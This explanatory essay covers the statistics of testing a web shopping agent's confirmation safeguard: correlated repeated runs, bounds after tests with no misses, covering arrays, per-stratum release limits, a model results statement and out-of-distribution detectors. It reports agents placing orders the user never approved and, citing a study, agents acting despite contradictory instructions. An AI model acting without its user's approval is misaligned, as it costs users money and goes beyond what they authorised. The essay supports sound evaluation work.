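Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation for AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), mostly by running each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks. These figures are for repeated runs of the same question. Nobody seems to have published one for page variants, so the 0.2 used here is an assumption.

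Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently on each question, but it is a disadvantage for a tester who has only a few variants. They also show that, for a fixed number of runs, using more questions with fewer repeats gives a more precise average. In their example, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. However, one confidence interval formula they recommend treats all runs as independent, so a safeguard tester shouldn't use it on repeated runs.

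### When the data contain no misses

After a clean test, nobody can estimate the correlation from the results. Every run has the same outcome, so the variance between variants and the total variance are both zero, and ρ is 0/0. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero in this case. The tester has to assume a value and should show how much the assumption matters:

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
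|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even these bounds are approximate, because different distributions of miss rates can have the same correlation. If about a quarter of variants have a miss rate of 25% and the rest have a miss rate of zero, the correlation is 0.2 and the exact bound is close to the 6.6% in the table. If the miss rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 3.3%.

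Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with such a beta distribution. Of the methods they tried on small grouped samples, only this one produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. But they generated the data from the same kind of model, which gave the method an advantage. After a clean test, its estimate also depends heavily on what the tester assumed about the correlation beforehand.

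A better way to estimate ρ is to use a test in which the agent does miss. The tester could run an earlier agent, or the current one with a weaker confirmation instruction, on the same variants. The correlation may differ for the finished safeguard, but the estimate is still better than a guess. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance estimate, so it reports the correlation both for all runs and for successful runs only. A safeguard tester has the same problem, since the miss rate counts only runs in which the agent placed an order.

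### Where to spend the runs

Because the average weights each variant by its share p(v), the tester is free to oversample, which means giving some variants more runs than their share. For a given total, the most precise average comes from making the number of runs on each variant proportional to

p(v) · √( m(v)[1 − m(v)] )

In the invented shop, the one-click page should get about a third of the runs, although only 10% of users see it. With 300 runs, this gives the average miss rate a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if the runs are split in proportion to users. If a miss on the one-click page caused ten times the loss of a miss elsewhere, and the tester wanted to estimate the expected loss instead of the miss rate, about 84% of the runs should go to that page.

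The tester doesn't know m(v) in advance and has to estimate it with a small pilot. Oversampling the rare page can also loosen the bound on the average miss rate. If the tester splits 300 runs evenly between the two pages and sees no misses, the bound is 1.8% instead of 1%, because the page that 90% of users see got only half of the runs. The looser bound may be worth accepting if a mistake on the rare page is serious.

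### Covering combinations of changes

Sampling works poorly for testing combinations of changes. Ten on-off changes allow 1,024 versions of a site, and most are too rare to meet by chance. If the tester can set the changes on a copy of the site, a covering array reduces the number of tests needed. A covering array is a list of tests that includes, for any t changes, every combination of their settings at least once. With t = 2, every two changes are tested with both on, both off, and each on without the other.

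Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, confirm that six tests cover all pairs of ten two-way factors. Their construction starts with a test in which everything is off. In the other five tests, each factor is on exactly three times, and no two factors have the same pattern:

| Test | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
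| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every factor is off in the first test. Each factor is on in three of the other five tests, so any two factors must be on together in at least one of them. No two factors are on in the same three tests, so each is also on at least once while the other is off.

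The case for such a small list rests on studies of ordinary software by NIST, the US standards institute. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single factor triggered 67% of the failures in one NASA application. Combinations of up to two factors accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. But they warn that testing only pairs of factors may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and call it insufficient for mission-critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is needed.

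Covering every pair of factors may not be enough. The one-click button, for example, appears only if the customer has signed in, has saved a card and is in the right arm. If these three factors are F1, F6 and F8 in the table, none of the six tests has all three on. According to Lawrence and colleagues, twelve tests cover every combination of three factors. Alternatively, the tester could make "one-click button or review page" a single factor, and then even the six tests would include the button. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which applies covering arrays to AI models that answer questions about images, also points out that the guarantee depends on how the tester defines the factors.

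Using covering arrays also assumes that a faulty combination fails every time someone tests it. An agent that fails 30% of the time on a faulty page will pass a single run 70% of the time. The tester needs nine runs of each test to have at least a 95% chance of catching the fault, so the six tests require 54 runs.

These runs don't estimate how often the safeguard will miss for users, however many times the tester repeats them. Each change is on in half of the tests, whereas a real site may show it to 5% of visitors. A covering array guarantees that each combination appears at least once, but not that they all appear equally often (NIST tutorial, 2019). Two misses in six tests show that something is wrong with the safeguard, but not that a third of purchases will go wrong. A tester can use the array on a copy of the site to find faults, then sample the live site to learn how often users would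 meet them.

### The average user, the worst stratum, or a limit for each

The developer then has to decide what result is good enough. One standard is the average miss rate over users. It predicts the total number of unapproved purchases, it is the easiest to measure, and a very rare page can't dominate it. It is probably the right number for comparing two agents. As a condition for release, it has a flaw: a good result on the common page can hide a bad one on the rare page, as it did in the invented shop. The average can also get worse without any change to the agent, if the shop shows more users the page on which the agent does badly.

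Judging the agent by its worst stratum avoids both problems. No mix of the tested variants can have an average miss rate above that of the worst one, so a rollout that shifts users among them can't break the promise. But the worst observed rate partly reflects bad luck. Suppose an agent's true miss rate is 2% in each of 12 strata, and the tester makes 50 runs in each. There is a 62% chance that at least one stratum shows a miss rate of 6% or more. Dividing users into more strata makes this worse, so a careful tester with 60 strata would appear to have a less safe agent than a careless one with three. A page that almost nobody sees could also block the release.

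A third standard sets a limit and requires enough runs to support the claim that every stratum stays below it. This protects users on rare pages without rewarding the tester for vague strata, but it needs the most runs. With 12 strata, a 5% limit requires 59 clean runs in each, or 708 in total, and a 1% limit requires 3,588 in total.

Those minimums assume no misses. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% limit, has only a 3% chance of completing 708 runs without a miss. If the tester instead makes 124 runs in each stratum, or 1,488 in total, and allows up to two misses in each, the same agent passes about 74% of the time, and the evidence that the miss rate is below 5% is equally strong.

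If all 12 strata must pass, the bounds don't need to be stricter. A stratum that is really above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the agent as a whole also has at most a 5% chance. But a developer who publishes 12 separate 95% bounds can't say with 95% confidence that all of them are right. If the strata are independent, that confidence could be as low as 54%.

The third standard seems best for purchases and other actions that are hard to undo, provided that the limit depends on the harm. For the unwanted €120 jacket, a miss costs €19.20 on average if the user can return it and €120 if the sale is final. To keep the expected loss below €1 per purchase, the miss rate must be under 5.2% for the returnable jacket, which takes 56 clean runs to show, and under 0.83% for the final sale, which takes 358. Where a mistake is cheap to reverse, the average is enough. Someone still has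 to decide how much loss is acceptable, since that isn't a statistical question.

### A model statement of results

A single percentage, such as the confirmation scores developers have published, does not show which users it covers. A fuller statement for the invented shop could read as follows.

> From 14 to 18 September 2026, the developer tested version 4 of its agent, in the released browser extension, on one shop's website. The test covers purchases by customers in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. A miss is an order the agent sent before the user had approved the product and total price. Every run used a different account or a fresh browser profile. The developer spread the runs over countries, desktop computers and phones in proportion to purchases, and has no separate results for each country or device type.

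| Stratum | Share of purchases | Misses / orders | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in, review page | 58% | 0 / 200 | 2% |
| Signed in, one-click button | 6% | 3 / 100 | 9% |
| Signed out, review page | 32% | 0 / 100 | 4% |
| Tablets and business accounts | 4% | Not tested | None |

The shares come from the agent's records for August 2026. The three bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Weighted by share, the estimated miss rate on the tested pages is 0.2%. Misses on those pages make up at most 3% of all purchases. If the agent missed every purchase in the untested conditions, total misses could reach 7% of purchases. The shop placed 100 accounts in the one-click arm for this test and confirmed that it was serving no other checkouts to these customers. The result does not cover other shops, subscriptions, or any checkout that the shop introduced after 18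 September.

The three bounds are slightly wider than the rule of three would give because they must all hold at once. More than half of the 7% comes from untested conditions, so a few dozen runs on tablets and business accounts would lower it more than hundreds of extra runs on the review page. Without the shop's confirmation, the developer would also have to say that 100 fresh profiles could have missed any page shown to fewer than about 3% of signed-out visitors.

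A reader can also use the separate rows to update the result without new runs, as long as the agent and the page stay the same. If the shop gave the one-click button to all signed-in customers, its share would rise from 6% to 64%, and the estimated miss rate across all purchases would be about 1.9%.

### The comparison with automated driving

Carmakers have a similar problem, since nobody can test an automated car on every road in every kind of weather. They specify an operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include geography, time of day, weather and types of road. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* summarizes an international standard that sets out a common taxonomy and format for describing these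 conditions.

The European Commission also uses the term in a regulation to define automated valet parking. In the United States, a bill described in congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act* would require manufacturers to define and publish the domain and ensure that their systems do not operate outside it.

The model statement only names the conditions in which a test result holds, while an operational design domain also restricts the product to specified conditions. According to Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an automated vehicle must continuously compare its actual conditions with the specification and switch to a fallback when it leaves the domain, for example by driving to a nearby parking place and waiting.

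A web agent has an easier fallback than a car because it can stop before a click and ask the user. This usually causes only a short delay, although a fare or the last item in stock may be gone by the time the user answers. However, it is harder for a web agent to detect that it has left the conditions it was tested in. Rain and road types don't depend on who is driving, but a shop can introduce a new checkout overnight and show it to one customer in twenty, and the agent sees the page but not the name of the experiment.

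### Could an agent stop on an untested variant?

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical way to detect unfamiliar situations. It measures how far the agent model's numerical representation of a screenshot and an instruction lies from the centre of the training examples. These distances form clusters, and if a new distance falls outside all of them, the agent stops and alerts the user.

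With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar tasks, the best existing method still accepted 31.75% of unfamiliar tasks on the web and 48.92% on smartphones. GEM made no errors on either of the two web datasets, but its results depended on the underlying model. With a model called OS-Atlas, accuracy was 83% on the web and 33% on smartphones.

Suppose the invented shop's agent used a detector as good as the best older method on the web. It would let through about a third of the 4% of purchases made in untested conditions, or 1.3% of all purchases. It would also needlessly interrupt about 4.8% of purchases, on pages the developer had tested. Many users would accept that, since the agent would only be asking a question.

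In practice the detector would probably do worse. Wu and colleagues tested whether a method can tell one whole dataset from others that have different apps and tasks. A one-click page may differ from a tested product page by a single button, which would hardly change the distance from the centre.

Relying on the agent to notice a problem by itself is also unsafe. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) gave agents instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen. Agents that did well on ordinary tasks often went ahead anyway. Making agents check whether the task was possible before acting helped considerably across five agents. An unfamiliar checkout is a different problem, because the task is possible and nothing on the page contradicts it.

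A simpler approach is to give the agent a list of the tested checkouts. Before each click, software compares the button's label, the visible price and terms, and the preselected options with the list. If nothing matches, it asks the user before clicking. It must also do this on product pages, because the one-click button appears there. If a shop changed its wording, the user would get unnecessary questions until the developer tested the new page and added it to the list.

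A list of this kind can't distinguish two page variants that look the same but place different orders, such as a monthly plan and a yearly one behind identical buttons. To catch the difference, the software would have to hold the order after the click and compare its contents with what the user approved. Zhang and colleagues' test software already intercepts orders on live sites, but it blocks them all, and a product would need to release the ones that match.
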